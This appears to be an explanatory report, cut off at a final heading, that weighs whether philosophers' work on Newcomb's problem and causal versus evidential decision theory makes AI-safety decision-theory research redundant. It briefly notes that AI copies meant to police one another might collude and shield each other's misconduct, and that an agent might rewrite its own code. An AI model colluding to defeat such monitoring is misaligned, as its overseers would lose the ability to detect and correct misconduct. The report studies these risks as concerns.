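# Does academic philosophy make AI-safety decision theory research redundant?

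## What is the claim that philosophy makes this research redundant?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will follow from its choices. Since 1969, philosophers in the field have spent much of their effort on a puzzle called Newcomb's problem and on the dispute it started between two accounts of rational choice, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). About forty years later, a different group of people took up the same puzzle. They worried that advanced AI could be dangerous and wanted to know how such a system would or should make decisions, and donors who shared the worry funded them. Much of their work came out of, or grew up around, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group. In this report, "AI-safety decision theory" means research on how agents should or do make decisions, done by people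 whose motive is to make advanced AI safe.

An obvious complaint is that the newcomers are paying for something universities already supply. As an argument, it runs like this:

1. Funders should prefer neglected problems, because money does more where few people are already at work.
2. Philosophers have worked on this problem for decades.
3. The philosophers' results answer what AI developers need to know.
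4. So extra money from AI-safety funders adds little.

The conclusion is about the value of additional funding, so someone can accept it and still think that decision theory matters enormously for AI. Showing that MIRI's theories are mistaken would not support the argument, because research can be mistaken without being redundant.

The preference for neglected problems comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation in that movement, compares working on a problem to picking fruit from a tree, where the first pickers take the low-hanging fruit and everyone after them works harder for less. Its *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* considers neglectedness alongside scale, solvability and personal fit, so the rule never settles a question alone. The essay *Against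 neglectedness* objects that the rule ignores how steeply returns fall, that it should count for less than even a shallow look at the particular problem, and that it fails for causes where partial progress does almost no good until someone combines the results. Decision theory for AI could well be a cause of that last kind, since nobody can program a theory whose central definition is missing. If so, a funder could learn rather little about the value of the next piece of work from how much has already been done.

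Nobody disputes that philosophers have worked on Newcomb's problem for decades. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, counts fifty-seven years of debate since the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print, with no consensus. This suggests that the easy progress has already been made and that more funding would achieve little, but it also suggests that philosophers have no agreed answer for an AI developer to borrow. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* makes the general point that a crowded problem may contain an approach that hardly anyone is trying. This may be true of Newcomb's problem, since a fair number of people have published on it but perhaps few of them have worked on decisions made by computer programs.

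The claim therefore depends mostly on its third premise, that the philosophers' results are the ones AI developers need. Judging that premise requires knowing what the theories are and where they disagree.

### Newcomb's problem, with the sums

You face two boxes. The first is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The second is transparent and holds $1,000. You may take the first box alone or both boxes. Earlier, a predictor studied you and put the million in the first box only if she predicted that you would take it alone. She has been right 99% of the time. She has now left, and nothing you do can change what is in the first box.

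| | She foresaw one box | She foresaw both |
|---|---|---|
| You take the first box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under EDT you choose the act that would be the best news, that is, the act with the highest expected value conditional on your doing it. Suppose you learn that you are going to take one box. Then it is 99% likely that the predictor foresaw this and filled it, and your expected winnings are 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Suppose instead you learn that you are going to take both. Now there is only a 1% chance that the first box is full, and the sum is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. An evidential decision theorist takes one box. (Anyone checking these figures against Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, will find $999,000 printed for the evidential agent's single box. That looks like a slip, since the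 paper gives $990,000 for the same gamble a few pages later.)

Under CDT you choose the act that can be expected to cause the best results. Your act has no effect on the contents of the first box, so you must use the same probability p that it is full when you evaluate either option. Taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000. Taking both is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which comes to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is therefore worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. If p is 1%, one box is worth $10,000 and both are worth $11,000. If p is 99%, the values are $990,000 and $991,000. A causal decision theorist therefore always takes both boxes, and a good predictor, knowing this, leaves the first box empty, so she gets $1,000.

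The predictor need not be anything like 99% accurate for the two theories to clash. Write R for her accuracy. EDT favours one box whenever

R × $1,000,000 > $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000,

which simplifies to R > 0.5005. At 50.05% the two options are worth the same to an evidential decision theorist, $500,500 each, and at anything above that she leaves the $1,000 behind. A coin toss gives 50%, so a predictor who is barely better than a coin is enough. The threshold depends on the prizes. With a first prize only ten times the second, as Neal points out, it rises to 55%, still a modest demand.

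The accuracy used in this calculation has to be the accuracy you should expect in your own case, given everything you know about yourself, which may differ from the predictor's record with the general public. If the predictor is right about 90% of people, you might suspect that you are in the other 10%. At 99.99%, that is harder to believe. Nozick thought that people would disagree only when the predictor was almost certain to be right, and that at 60% everyone would take both boxes. Neal thinks Nozick was wrong about that, and at 60% the evidential calculation does give a much higher expected payoff for taking one box ($600,000) than for taking two ($401,000).

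### What MIRI's theories add

Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI set out functional decision theory (FDT) in their 2017 paper. They start from the question of how the predictor can be so accurate. Presumably she has a model of how you think. They compare you and her to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If you type 6288 + 1048 into both, both will show 7336. The calculators agree because they compute the same function, even though neither affects the other.

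An FDT agent thinks of her decision as the output of a mathematical function that her brain computes and that the predictor's model of her also computes, at least approximately. She chooses as if she were setting that output wherever the function is computed. If the output is "one box", she takes one box, and with probability 0.99 the predictor foresaw this and filled the first box, so her expected sum is $990,000. If the output is "both boxes", the first box is full with probability 0.01 and her expected sum is $11,000, so she takes one box.

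FDT and EDT can recommend different choices when the predictor works by some other means, although their numbers and choice are the same here, which may make FDT look like a new label for an old theory. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a critic's essay, describes a predictor who merely checks for a gene that tends to go with taking both boxes. EDT still favours taking one box, because doing so would be good news about your genes. But an FDT agent is supposed to take both, because nobody has modelled your reasoning and the gene does not depend on the output of your decision function.

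All three theories share one recipe. For each available act the agent builds a hypothetical world, works out the expected value (V, below) in that world, and then takes the act with the highest figure. They differ in how much of the world they let change:

- EDT maximises E(V | act = a). The agent conditions on the act, and everything correlated with it shifts too.
- CDT maximises E(V | do(act = a)). The "do" marks an intervention, a notion from Judea Pearl's work on causation: the agent sets the act by hand, updates what the act causes, and leaves the rest alone.
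- FDT maximises E(V | do(output of my decision function = a)). The agent sets the output by hand and updates whatever depends on it, including the prediction.

The choice among the three theories usually makes no difference. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner on a grid, which can move in four directions or suck up dirt. Its acts are correlated only with their own effects, so even EDT, the simplest of the three to program, works well. The theories recommend different acts when something is correlated with the agent's choice without being an effect of it, and the standard example is a predictor.

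FDT's third kind of hypothetical creates a difficulty. A decision function gives one output for a given problem, and it could not have given another, just as 6288 + 1048 could not have had a different sum. When Topper asks what would happen if the function returned a different answer, the "if" clause describes a mathematical impossibility. Philosophers call a conditional like this, or one that begins "if 7 were even", a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for evaluating counterpossibles. They assume that the agent already has a correct map of what depends on the function's output, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to construct one.

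Under updateless decision theory (UDT), you also follow the policy that looked best before you learned which situation you are in. The usual example comes from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*. A perfectly honest and reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she gives you $10,000, provided that you would have paid her $100 had it landed tails. It has landed tails, and she asks for the $100. Paying now gains you nothing, so followers of CDT and EDT both keep their money. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing, so a follower of UDT pays.

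A causal or evidential agent who heard about the game in advance would want to be someone who pays, but would refuse when the moment came. The LessWrong wiki's entry on *updateless decision theory* explains why this troubled people thinking about AI. A machine whose earlier and later preferences conflict in this way has a reason to rewrite itself, which is risky. This argument is about idealised agents and isn't based on any observed system, but it explains why people motivated by safety cared about coin tosses and honest predictors.

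Eliezer Yudkowsky was writing about Newcomb's problem on the blog Overcoming Bias by January 2008. According to the unofficial *Timeline of decision theory*, he started the discussion forum LessWrong in February 2009, Nesov introduced his coin toss on 19 March, and Wei Dai posted *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the first description of what became UDT, on 13 August. Dai wrote it partly because he doubted that Yudkowsky would soon publish his own theory, timeless decision theory. Yudkowsky responded with a summary, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, and published a fuller account in 2010. According to Bensinger's *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a record of a conversation between MIRI researchers and staff of the funder Open Philanthropy, timeless decision theory was later replaced because its followers refuse to pay in Nesov's case. Bensinger describes FDT as an umbrella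 term for the approaches that resemble UDT, and the 2017 paper as a first attempt to explain them to mainstream philosophers. The work is therefore older than the paper that philosophers usually discuss, and some of it began with forum members rather than with the institute.

### Three ways to resist the argument

One objection to the third premise is that the two groups are asking different questions. Philosophers mostly want to know what makes a decision rational (a criterion of rightness), while someone building a machine wants a method of deciding that will turn out well (a decision procedure). A causal decision theorist can hold that taking both boxes is the rational act and still advise against building a machine that takes both, because a machine that takes one box ends up with more money. If the questions are this separate, fifty-seven years of work on the philosophers' question may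 contain very little that a builder can use, and the third premise fails. If the questions are closely linked, the premise may largely stand.

Another reply is that the two fields share a question, but AI raises problems within it that philosophers have not addressed. Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with access to its own source code and a string of bits containing all its memories and sensory data, and to consider how it should choose its output. People do not face choices in quite that form. In Bensinger's record, the MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant says that most decision theorists have not really considered the outlook on which "I am an algorithm" and not a physical object. Garrabrant is an interested party, and his claim needs checking against what philosophers have published. To support the reply, there must also be results that came from taking this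 setting seriously and were not already in the older literature.

The remaining reply is that philosophers may not do this research, even if they have the right tools and could solve the problems that AI raises. The redundancy argument depends on the unstated assumption that universities will produce the relevant research without money from safety funders. But an academic who can publish on the classic puzzles may have no reason to spend a year on agents that read each other's source code. In that case, the money funds work that would otherwise not get done. How much it funds is an empirical question that depends on what grants to MIRI and others paid for and what the same people would have done without them.

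## What did philosophers establish about Newcomb's problem?

By 1981, philosophers had published most of the basic ideas. They had found the conflict between two standard principles of choice and written formulas for causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). They had also noticed that the puzzle arises whenever two people who think alike face each other, which is close to the situation of two copies of one program. The case that AI-safety research on decision theory is redundant can start from this work. The later literature adds theorems, test cases and several rounds of revisions.

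### From Nozick to Lewis

A physicist, William Newcomb, invented the puzzle, and Nozick published it in 1969. Most philosophers at the time knew Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, according to the *Preface to this edition* (2016) in the reissue of Ellery Eells's book on rational decision. Philosophers now call that theory EDT. Nozick set EDT against the principle of dominance, under which you should choose one act over another if it gives a better result in every possible state of the world. Taking both boxes gives $1,000 more whether the first box is full or empty, so it dominates.

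But dominance reasoning is safe only when the states do not depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. He ignores the fact that studying makes him more likely to pass. CDT and EDT differ over what "depend" should mean. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the first box depend on your choice probabilistically, since a full box is far more likely given that you take it alone, but not causally. You should therefore take both boxes if causal dependence is what matters, but if probabilistic dependence is what matters, the two-boxer is making the student's mistake.

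Robert Stalnaker proposed the causal answer in a letter to David Lewis in 1972. He replaced the probability of a state given an act with the probability of the conditional "if I were to do this, that state would obtain". Your choice has no effect on the prediction, so this probability is the same for either act. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in 1978 and distinguished causal from evidential theories. They also distinguished an act's value as news from its utility, which is how well it brings about what you want.

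Conditionals caused trouble of their own. It may be neither true that a coin would land heads if you flipped it nor true that it would land tails, and then the probabilities do not add up to one. Brian Skyrms (1980) and Lewis (1981) avoided this by putting the causal information into the states. Lewis called each state a dependency hypothesis, a full account of how the things you care about do and do not depend causally on what you do now. His formula for the expected utility of an act A is

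EU(A) = Σ P(Kᵢ) × U(Kᵢ and A),

where the K's are the dependency hypotheses. Only two matter in Newcomb's problem: "the box is full whatever I do" and "the box is empty whatever I do". Put probabilities p and 1 − p on them and the formula reproduces the causal sum worked out earlier.

It matters that the states are dependency hypotheses. Suppose a programmer uses the same formula but divides the world into "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", with probabilities of 99% and 1%. The formula then gives the evidential figures and favours one box. Lewis saw that the formula's answer depends on how the states are divided, and Howard Sobel and James Joyce later found versions of CDT that give the same answer for any division. Without a result like theirs, a machine's choice could depend on how an engineer happened to divide up the possibilities.

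Gibbard and Harper also pointed out that Newcomb's problem doesn't need a predictor, as did Lewis in 1979. In Lewis's version, you and another prisoner sit in separate cells, and each of you may take a box containing $1,000. If either of you leaves the box, the other receives a million. The four possible sums are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with your partner's choice in place of the prediction. If your partner thinks as you do, leaving your box is good evidence that he will leave his, but it has no effect on his choice, so EDT recommends leaving the box and CDT recommends taking it.

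### Riches and tickles

The main argument for taking one box is that people who do so get rich (philosophers call this the "why ain'cha rich?" argument). Causal decision theorists accept that they do, but reply that the predictor rewards irrationality.

The argument for taking both boxes compares people who had the same opportunities. Someone facing a full box can get $1,000,000 by taking only that box or $1,001,000 by taking both, and someone facing an empty one can get nothing or $1,000, so taking both pays $1,000 more in either situation. One-boxers are richer overall because most of them face full boxes, and nothing they do at the moment of choice puts the money there. Sobel held that this remains true even if the predictor is infallible. The two sides therefore seem stuck on whether to compare kinds of people or the acts open to a single person.

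The argument that one-boxers end up richer also causes trouble for EDT. In a version of the problem where both boxes are transparent, the predictor puts a million in the first box only if she foresees that you would take it alone on seeing the money there. Because you can already see what is in the box, your choice gives you no evidence about its contents, and EDT joins CDT in recommending both boxes. People who would take one box get the million, and people who follow EDT don't. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who defends CDT, found when teaching undergraduates that few of his one-boxers were evidential decision theorists. Many agreed after some discussion that their reasoning favoured one box in the transparent case too. They were attracted by the benefit of being committed in advance, which is the starting point for theories built on dispositions and plans. Causal decision theorists can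 welcome such a commitment and still call the act itself irrational.

The best-known trouble for EDT comes from medicine. Suppose an inherited condition causes both a disease and a liking for some pleasant and harmless activity. EDT seems to tell you to abstain, because indulging would be bad news about your health, although abstaining protects nobody. Eells argued in the early 1980s that EDT gives no such advice to someone who knows her own mind. The condition affects her choice through the liking, and she can notice the liking (the "tickle") before she chooses. After that, indulging tells her nothing more:

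P(disease | liking and indulging) = P(disease | liking and abstaining).

Philosophers say that the liking screens off the act from the disease. The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem if your beliefs and desires are the common cause of your choice and the prediction. Suppose that, given what you know about your beliefs and desires, you think the box is 70% likely to be full whichever act you choose. Taking one box then has an expected value of $700,000 and taking both has an expected value of $701,000, so EDT recommends taking both, as CDT does.

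Lewis and John Pollock objected that some agents do not know their own beliefs and desires, and a theory of rational choice should cover those agents too. Paul Horwich added that someone might know what she wants without knowing how her wants produce her choice. Eells then built a version of the tickle defence in which the agent learns about herself as she deliberates. Sobel replied that even this version does not make the theories agree in every case, and that where EDT does get the right answer, it gets it for the wrong reason. Simon Huttegger (2023) worked out a detailed reconciliation and noted that it can break down when the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does. A predictor who has read a program's code could easily be in that position, so the defence looks least secure for the agents that interest AI researchers most.

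### What a representation theorem shows

Much of the mathematics in this literature concerns representation theorems. Such a theorem shows that if an agent's preferences among acts meet certain conditions, there are a probability function and a utility function for which the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. One such condition is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

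Philosophers count this as support because each condition can look reasonable on its own, even to someone who sees no reason to multiply probabilities by utilities. Accepting them all commits you to preferring as an expected-utility maximiser would. The theorem also gives a way to measure probabilities and utilities from preferences.

A representation theorem cannot settle the argument between CDT and EDT, because both theories have one. Jeffrey gave a theorem for EDT, Brad Armendt gave one for CDT in 1986, and Joyce (1999) proved a general theorem that yields either theory, depending on how one interprets the probability of a state on the supposition of an act. The probabilities that such a theorem derives from a person's bets can also differ from what he believes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who is confused about bets bets as if a coin had a 60%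 chance of heads, although the record of past tosses leads him to believe that the chance is 40%, and the theorem gives 60%.

### The psychopath button

In 2007 Andy Egan published what many philosophers took to be a counterexample to CDT. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he would much rather live in a world with them than die. He is also fairly sure that only a psychopath would press such a button. The following values fit the story:

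| | Paul is a psychopath | Paul is not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| He presses | −90 | +10 |
| He does not press | 0 | 0 |

Paul is at first almost certain that he won't press the button, and he thinks he is only 5% likely to be a psychopath. Pressing would not make him one, so the expected value of pressing under CDT is 0.05 × (−90) + 0.95 × 10 = 5. Not pressing is worth 0, so under CDT it seems he should press. But if he is 95% likely to be a psychopath given that he presses, the expected value of pressing under EDT is 0.95 × (−90) + 0.05 × 10 = −85. Under EDT, then, he should not press, which is also what most people think.

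Gibbard and Harper had described a similar case in 1978. A man knows that Death, who predicts well, will be waiting for him tonight in either Damascus or Aleppo. Whichever city he decides on, he has evidence that he would be safer in the other. Causal decision theorists therefore already had some tools for such cases when Egan's paper appeared.

One of them is Jeffrey's idea of ratifiability. An act is ratifiable if it still has the highest expected utility once you suppose that you have decided on it. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable. If you have decided to take one box, it is probably full, but taking both would still be worth $1,000 more. Paul has no ratifiable act. If he has decided to press, pressing is worth −85, so not pressing is better. If he has decided not to press, the chance that he is a psychopath is back at 5% and pressing is worth 5. A causal decision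 theorist who requires ratifiability can therefore say that CDT does not endorse pressing, but she still has to say what Paul should do. The man in Damascus can toss a coin, if Death cannot predict the result.

Skyrms modelled how such an agent's opinions change as he deliberates. Let x be the probability Paul gives to pressing. His probability of being a psychopath is then 0.95x + 0.05(1 − x). As he becomes more inclined to press, x rises and so does the probability that the button would kill him. The two acts are equally good when that probability reaches 10%, since 0.1 × (−90) + 0.9 × 10 = 0, and this happens when x is 1/18, or about 5.6%. Below that value he has reason to become more inclined to press, and above it less, so his deliberation settles there. On this account, the original calculation was premature because it used a probability that Paul would revise once he knew the result.

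Frank Arntzenius and Joyce both accept that deliberation can end in a probability rather than an act. Arntzenius thinks the regret Paul may feel over whichever act follows counts against the act's rationality, and Joyce does not. Schwarz likewise holds that CDT leaves Paul undecided and unsure whether he is a psychopath. Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood reject this approach because they think deliberation ought to settle on an option. Isaac Levi had objected earlier that people deliberating have no probabilities for their own acts, in which case there is no x to adjust. Joyce replied that they may have them.

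Another repair measures how badly each act fails to be ratifiable. If Paul presses the button, he does 85 worse than he would have by refraining, whereas if he refrains, he does only 5 worse than he would have by pressing. J. Dmitri Gallow and David Barnett propose choosing the act with the smaller shortfall, so Paul should not press. Gallow (2020) points out in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* that his theory's advice does not depend on how likely you think you are to choose each act. Ordinary CDT's advice does, which is why it kept reversing its advice to Paul. Jack Spencer (2023) objects that the proposal sometimes forbids an act even though the agent is going to choose it and it has better prospects than any other.

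Philosophers still disagree about how much Egan's cases weaken CDT. In *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths*, Timothy Luke Williamson (2019) writes that cases like these had reversed a widespread view that CDT was more successful than EDT, and he defends CDT against them. Ahmed (2010) is a critic of CDT, but he concludes in *Smokers and psychos* that Egan's cases do not refute the theory unless Newcomb's problem already does.

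### Ahmed's defence of evidential decision theory

Ahmed's 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* is the longest recent defence of EDT, and Schwarz discussed it chapter by chapter on his blog. Ahmed looks for realistic cases in which EDT gives obviously bad advice and rejects most candidates. The ones he accepts are versions of the prisoner's dilemma, where EDT recommends cooperating with someone similar to you. Schwarz concedes that neither EDT's answer nor CDT's is obviously wrong in those cases. This weakens the medical argument against EDT, which had been a large part of the case for CDT.

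Ahmed also attacks CDT directly in *Causal Decision Theory is false*, where Suzie must choose between two bets on a proposition P. Bet 1 wins her $10 if P is true and loses her $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins her $1 if P is true and loses her $10 if it is false. Bet 1 is therefore $9 better whether or not P is true. P is the claim that the past was such as to cause her to take Bet 2. She cannot affect the past, so under CDT she should take Bet 1. But P is false if she takes Bet 1 and true if she takes Bet 2, so she is certain to lose $1 if she follows CDT and would be certain to win $1 if she took Bet 2.

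A committed two-boxer can reply that this is Newcomb's problem again, with the past as a perfect predictor. When Suzie loses her dollar on Bet 1, P is false, so Bet 2 would have cost her $10. The reply is consistent but harder to accept than in Newcomb's problem, because the two-boxer can't blame an eccentric predictor for rewarding irrational people. Schwarz calls a related argument of Ahmed's, about agents who are confident that the laws of nature are deterministic, "a powerful challenge to CDT".

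Causal decision theorists disagree about how to respond to this difficulty. Adam Elga gave a formal proof of it, and Fusco (2023) defends CDT by treating the laws of nature as predictors and accounting for how an agent's opinions change as she decides. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, thinks that Newcomb's cases support CDT and Ahmed's support EDT, so neither theory is correct as it stands. He proposes judging an act by how likely it is to turn out well in possible worlds that match ours in everything the decision does not causally affect.

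Ahmed also objects that in some sequences of choices, an agent who applies CDT at each step ends up worse off than if she had followed another plan available to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that an agent can choose only what she controls directly. She cannot carry out next week's choice now, so the sequence is rational if each choice in it is rational. Many philosophers find this reply natural for people, but it is less obviously right for a machine whose designer can fix the whole sequence before switching it on.

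### What philosophers believe

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey asked professional philosophers about Newcomb's problem. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 39% of the 1,071 who answered accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31% accepted or leaned towards one, and 31% gave some other answer. The figures add up to slightly over 100% because respondents could endorse more than one answer. Another 714 people, two in five of the survey's 1,785 respondents, skipped the question or were not familiar enough with it to answer.

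Specialists favor two-boxing by a much wider margin. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 73% of decision theorists chose two boxes and 21% chose one, or about 35 people against 10 in a group of only 48. This is a clear majority, though not a consensus, and it fits the usual description of CDT as the prevailing theory among those who distinguish it from EDT. The survey asked which act is rational and did not ask what kind of agent respondents would build.

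### What an AI designer could use

AI researchers already use these definitions. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, draw decision problems as networks of causes, with an extra node for the rule the agent follows. Conditioning on the decision makes it evidence about the rule and, through the rule, about the prediction, while intervening on the decision cuts its link back to the rule. The difference affects what data a builder needs. For an evidential agent, it is enough to record what similar agents chose and how they fared. For a causal agent, the builder would ideally assign acts at random, in a way the predictor could not foresee.

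Their paper also gives a practical reason to care about Lewis's prisoners. Some safety proposals have several AI systems police one another, on the assumption that each will report the others' misconduct. Copies that reason evidentially might protect one another instead, just as Lewis's similar prisoners would both leave the $1,000.

A designer could use the failure cases as tests, since philosophers have worked out what each theory recommends in them. Some theorems could be used in the same way. Michael Nielsen (2024) showed that only CDT respects the value of information, roughly the principle that you should never turn down free evidence before a choice. EDT violates this principle in Newcomb's problem. If an evidential agent looks inside the first box before choosing, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, and a 99% predictor will probably have foreseen that. Her expected payoff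 is therefore $11,000 if she looks and $990,000 if she doesn't. She would pay up to $979,000 to avoid a free look, which is alarming in a machine that is supposed to gather evidence.

Other recent results rule out combinations of features that a designer might want. Gallow (2024) argues that a theory that removes the instability in cases like Paul's must also give up the sure-thing principle, a relative of dominance. Rhys Borchert and Spencer (2024) argue that the available solutions to those cases are hard to reconcile with taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Philosophers are also still writing about the original puzzle, and Neal (2026) reopens the question of how accurate the predictor has to be.

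The third premise of the redundancy argument is right about definitions, test cases and many theorems, and a safety researcher who worked these out from scratch would be wasting a donor's money. It is wrong if it means that philosophers have settled which theory to use. They still disagree about whether to take one box or two, about agents who believe in deterministic laws, and about what to do when no act is ratifiable. The last disagreement may be the biggest problem for someone building an AI, because Joyce can leave Paul undecided, but a program has to either press the button or not. The standard principles also describe ideal agents in ideal circumstances, with no limits on their reasoning, unlike any real machine.

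## Are philosophers and AI safety researchers asking the same question?

In November 2019, during a question-and-answer thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked Buck Shlegeris, who then did research and outreach at MIRI, why academic decision theorists seemed so unimpressed by MIRI's theories. Shlegeris replied that he had read the philosophers' criticisms and found them unpersuasive, though he was uncomfortable disagreeing with the obvious experts. He also wondered whether the critics would build an AI that follows causal decision theory.

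Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher with some sympathy for CDT, said he wouldn't build a machine that runs CDT, and that he didn't think the few other supporters he knew would either. He saw no inconsistency in this, because people use "CDT" for both a criterion of rightness (R_CDT) and a decision procedure (P_CDT). R_CDT holds that a decision is rational only if it can be expected to cause the largest increase in value. P_CDT is an algorithm that outputs only the acts R_CDT counts as rational. Under R_CDT, building a machine is an act to be evaluated by its effects, and installing P_CDT in a machine that will meet predictors has bad effects.

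The distinction is familiar from moral philosophy. MacAskill (2019) explains it with chess in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. A player wins by checkmate, but one who thinks only about checkmate will do worse than one who follows rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. Similarly, a utilitarian can believe that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing and still advise people to follow simple rules like "almost never lie".

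Garfinkel thought that philosophers mostly argue about criteria and safety researchers mostly argue about procedures. He also thought that the rival criteria usually recommend building the same machine, so safety researchers had no pressing need to engage with the academic literature. He blamed MIRI for some of the confusion, because the abstract of the functional decision theory (FDT) paper presents FDT as a normative theory and philosophers naturally criticised it as one. MacAskill had similarly complained that Yudkowsky and Soares mostly judge theories by how much utility an agent gets from running them, which is a test of procedures. If so, FDT is "not playing the same game as CDT or EDT", and it is odd to compare them as rivals.

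### Bensinger's reply

Rob Bensinger of MIRI disagreed. He argued that asking what makes a decision good in an AI is the same as asking what makes it good in a brain. The rules of arithmetic are the same for people and calculators, even though they work out sums differently, and he saw no reason for decisions to be different.

He also rejected the idea that MIRI cares mainly about procedures. MIRI was looking for general truths about good reasoning, and it described algorithms to find out what a rule implies. Philosophers do this too. Joyce and Arntzenius both responded to the case of the man choosing between Damascus and Aleppo by describing, step by step, how he should deliberate. Bensinger added that MIRI worked on decision theory because the strange advice CDT and EDT give in some cases suggested that nobody understood decision-making very well, and never because it feared someone would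 install CDT in an AI. MIRI hoped that clearing up the confusion would help people understand how powerful optimising systems work.

Garfinkel's division of labour therefore seems too simple, at least as a description of what MIRI was trying to do. The distinction could still be sound, because someone can want to know both which acts are rational and which algorithm to install, and the answers may differ.

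They then argued about whether R_CDT is defective because it recommends abandoning P_CDT. Philosophers call such a theory self-effacing. Bensinger thought this was a serious defect. A disciplined follower of CDT would prepare for future predictors by becoming someone who takes one box, and he found it odd to keep calling two-boxing "correct" after that. Garfinkel replied that many people think utilitarianism is self-effacing and few think this refutes it. He was more troubled by the rival criterion, on which an act is rational if the best lifelong procedure would have chosen it, because it sometimes recommends acts that will definitely make things worse.

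Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes shows why a theory can't easily avoid both recommending choices that make things worse and recommending that you become someone who won't follow it. A theory that never lets you make things worse must recommend taking both boxes once you can see the million. But anyone who cares about results should arrange beforehand to be someone who wouldn't take both. Garfinkel admitted that he had little except intuition to offer on which fault is worse.

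### Is the dispute about words?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks much of the disagreement is about how to use words like "right". He expects most causal decision theorists to agree that they should stop doing the "right" thing if they could instead become the kind of agent they would like to be. He also thinks updateless decision theory and its relatives are obviously better suited to building AI than causal or evidential decision theory. On his view, a philosopher and a safety researcher could agree about everything a machine should do and still disagree about whether to call that behavior rational.

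The two groups use some words differently. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Bensinger guesses that people around MIRI would count about eight decision theories among ten algorithms, while a philosopher might count two.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (Schmied, 2026) proposes that philosophers keep the word "rational" for acts, and that the work that grew up around MIRI be renamed commitment theory. Commitment theory would study which commitments an agent should make in advance, even though keeping them may later be irrational. Wei Dai, who first described UDT, objected in the comments that he didn't want to give up the word "rational". He thought it made no sense to accept that people should force their future selves to be irrational before ruling out a more elegant account, in which they should do what is rational at all times.

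Dai's objection suggests that, for some of the people involved, the dispute is about more than vocabulary. A practical way to check Christiano's view is to ask supporters of the different criteria to build a machine for the same world. If the dispute is only verbal, they should write the same code.

### A program that rewrites itself

Suppose a program follows CDT and can rewrite its own code only once, at 7 p.m. At 8 p.m. it will face Newcomb's problem with the usual prizes and a predictor that is right 99% of the time.

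If the predictor will read the code at 7.30, rewriting it affects what she puts in the box. Code that takes one box is then worth $990,000 and code that takes both $11,000, so the program rewrites itself to take one box.

Now suppose she read the code at 6.30 and has already filled the box or left it empty. Nothing the program does at 7 can change that, so new code that takes both boxes is worth $1,000 more than new code that takes one. The program therefore makes sure its new version will take both. But a good predictor could have worked this out from the old code, so the box is probably empty, and the expected winnings are $11,000.

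The resulting agent has the nickname "Son of CDT". A program that has followed UDT all along takes one box in both cases, because that was the best policy before any prediction. The expected winnings are:

| | Original CDT program, never rewritten | Son of CDT | UDT program |
|---|---|---|---|
| She reads the code after 7 p.m. | $11,000 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| She read the code before 7 p.m. | $11,000 | $11,000 | $990,000 |

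Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes the moment of rewriting as having "magical significance" for such an agent. Bensinger thought this made the theory ugly as well as bad for the agent, since nothing about 7 p.m. seems relevant to what a good decision is. How the original program rewrites itself depends on whether the rewriting can influence the prediction, and the time is only a rough guide to that. The rewriting can't influence a predictor who copied the old code at 6.30 p.m. and consults the copy at 9 p.m., or a distant agent who happens to think like the program and never hears about the change.

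So the best machine to build sometimes depends on the criterion. Whenever a machine meets a prediction that its design could not influence, a designer who accepts R_CDT will think that a UDT machine gives away $1,000, while one who accepts the updateless criterion will think that Son of CDT gives up $979,000. Garfinkel moved partway towards this view during the exchange. He still thought that all the theories favour machines that take one box, and that anyone building twin machines should make them cooperate, but he became less sure that the theories agree about machines whose similarity has some other source.

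Lewis's example of two prisoners can be adapted to illustrate this. Each prisoner can take $1,000 or leave it, and if he leaves it, the other receives a million. Suppose that machines replace the prisoners and that one company builds both. The designer's choice settles what both machines do, so even a causal decision theorist makes them leave the $1,000, and each gets a million. Now suppose that two companies build one machine each, and that their designers have had the same training and reason in the same way. A causal decision theorist at either company notes that her design has no effect on the other machine, and that hers gets $1,000 more by taking the money, whatever the other does. Both designers therefore make their machines take the money, and each machine gets $1,000. If both designers accepted the updateless criterion and knew how alike they were, each machine would get a million.

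### How often could this matter?

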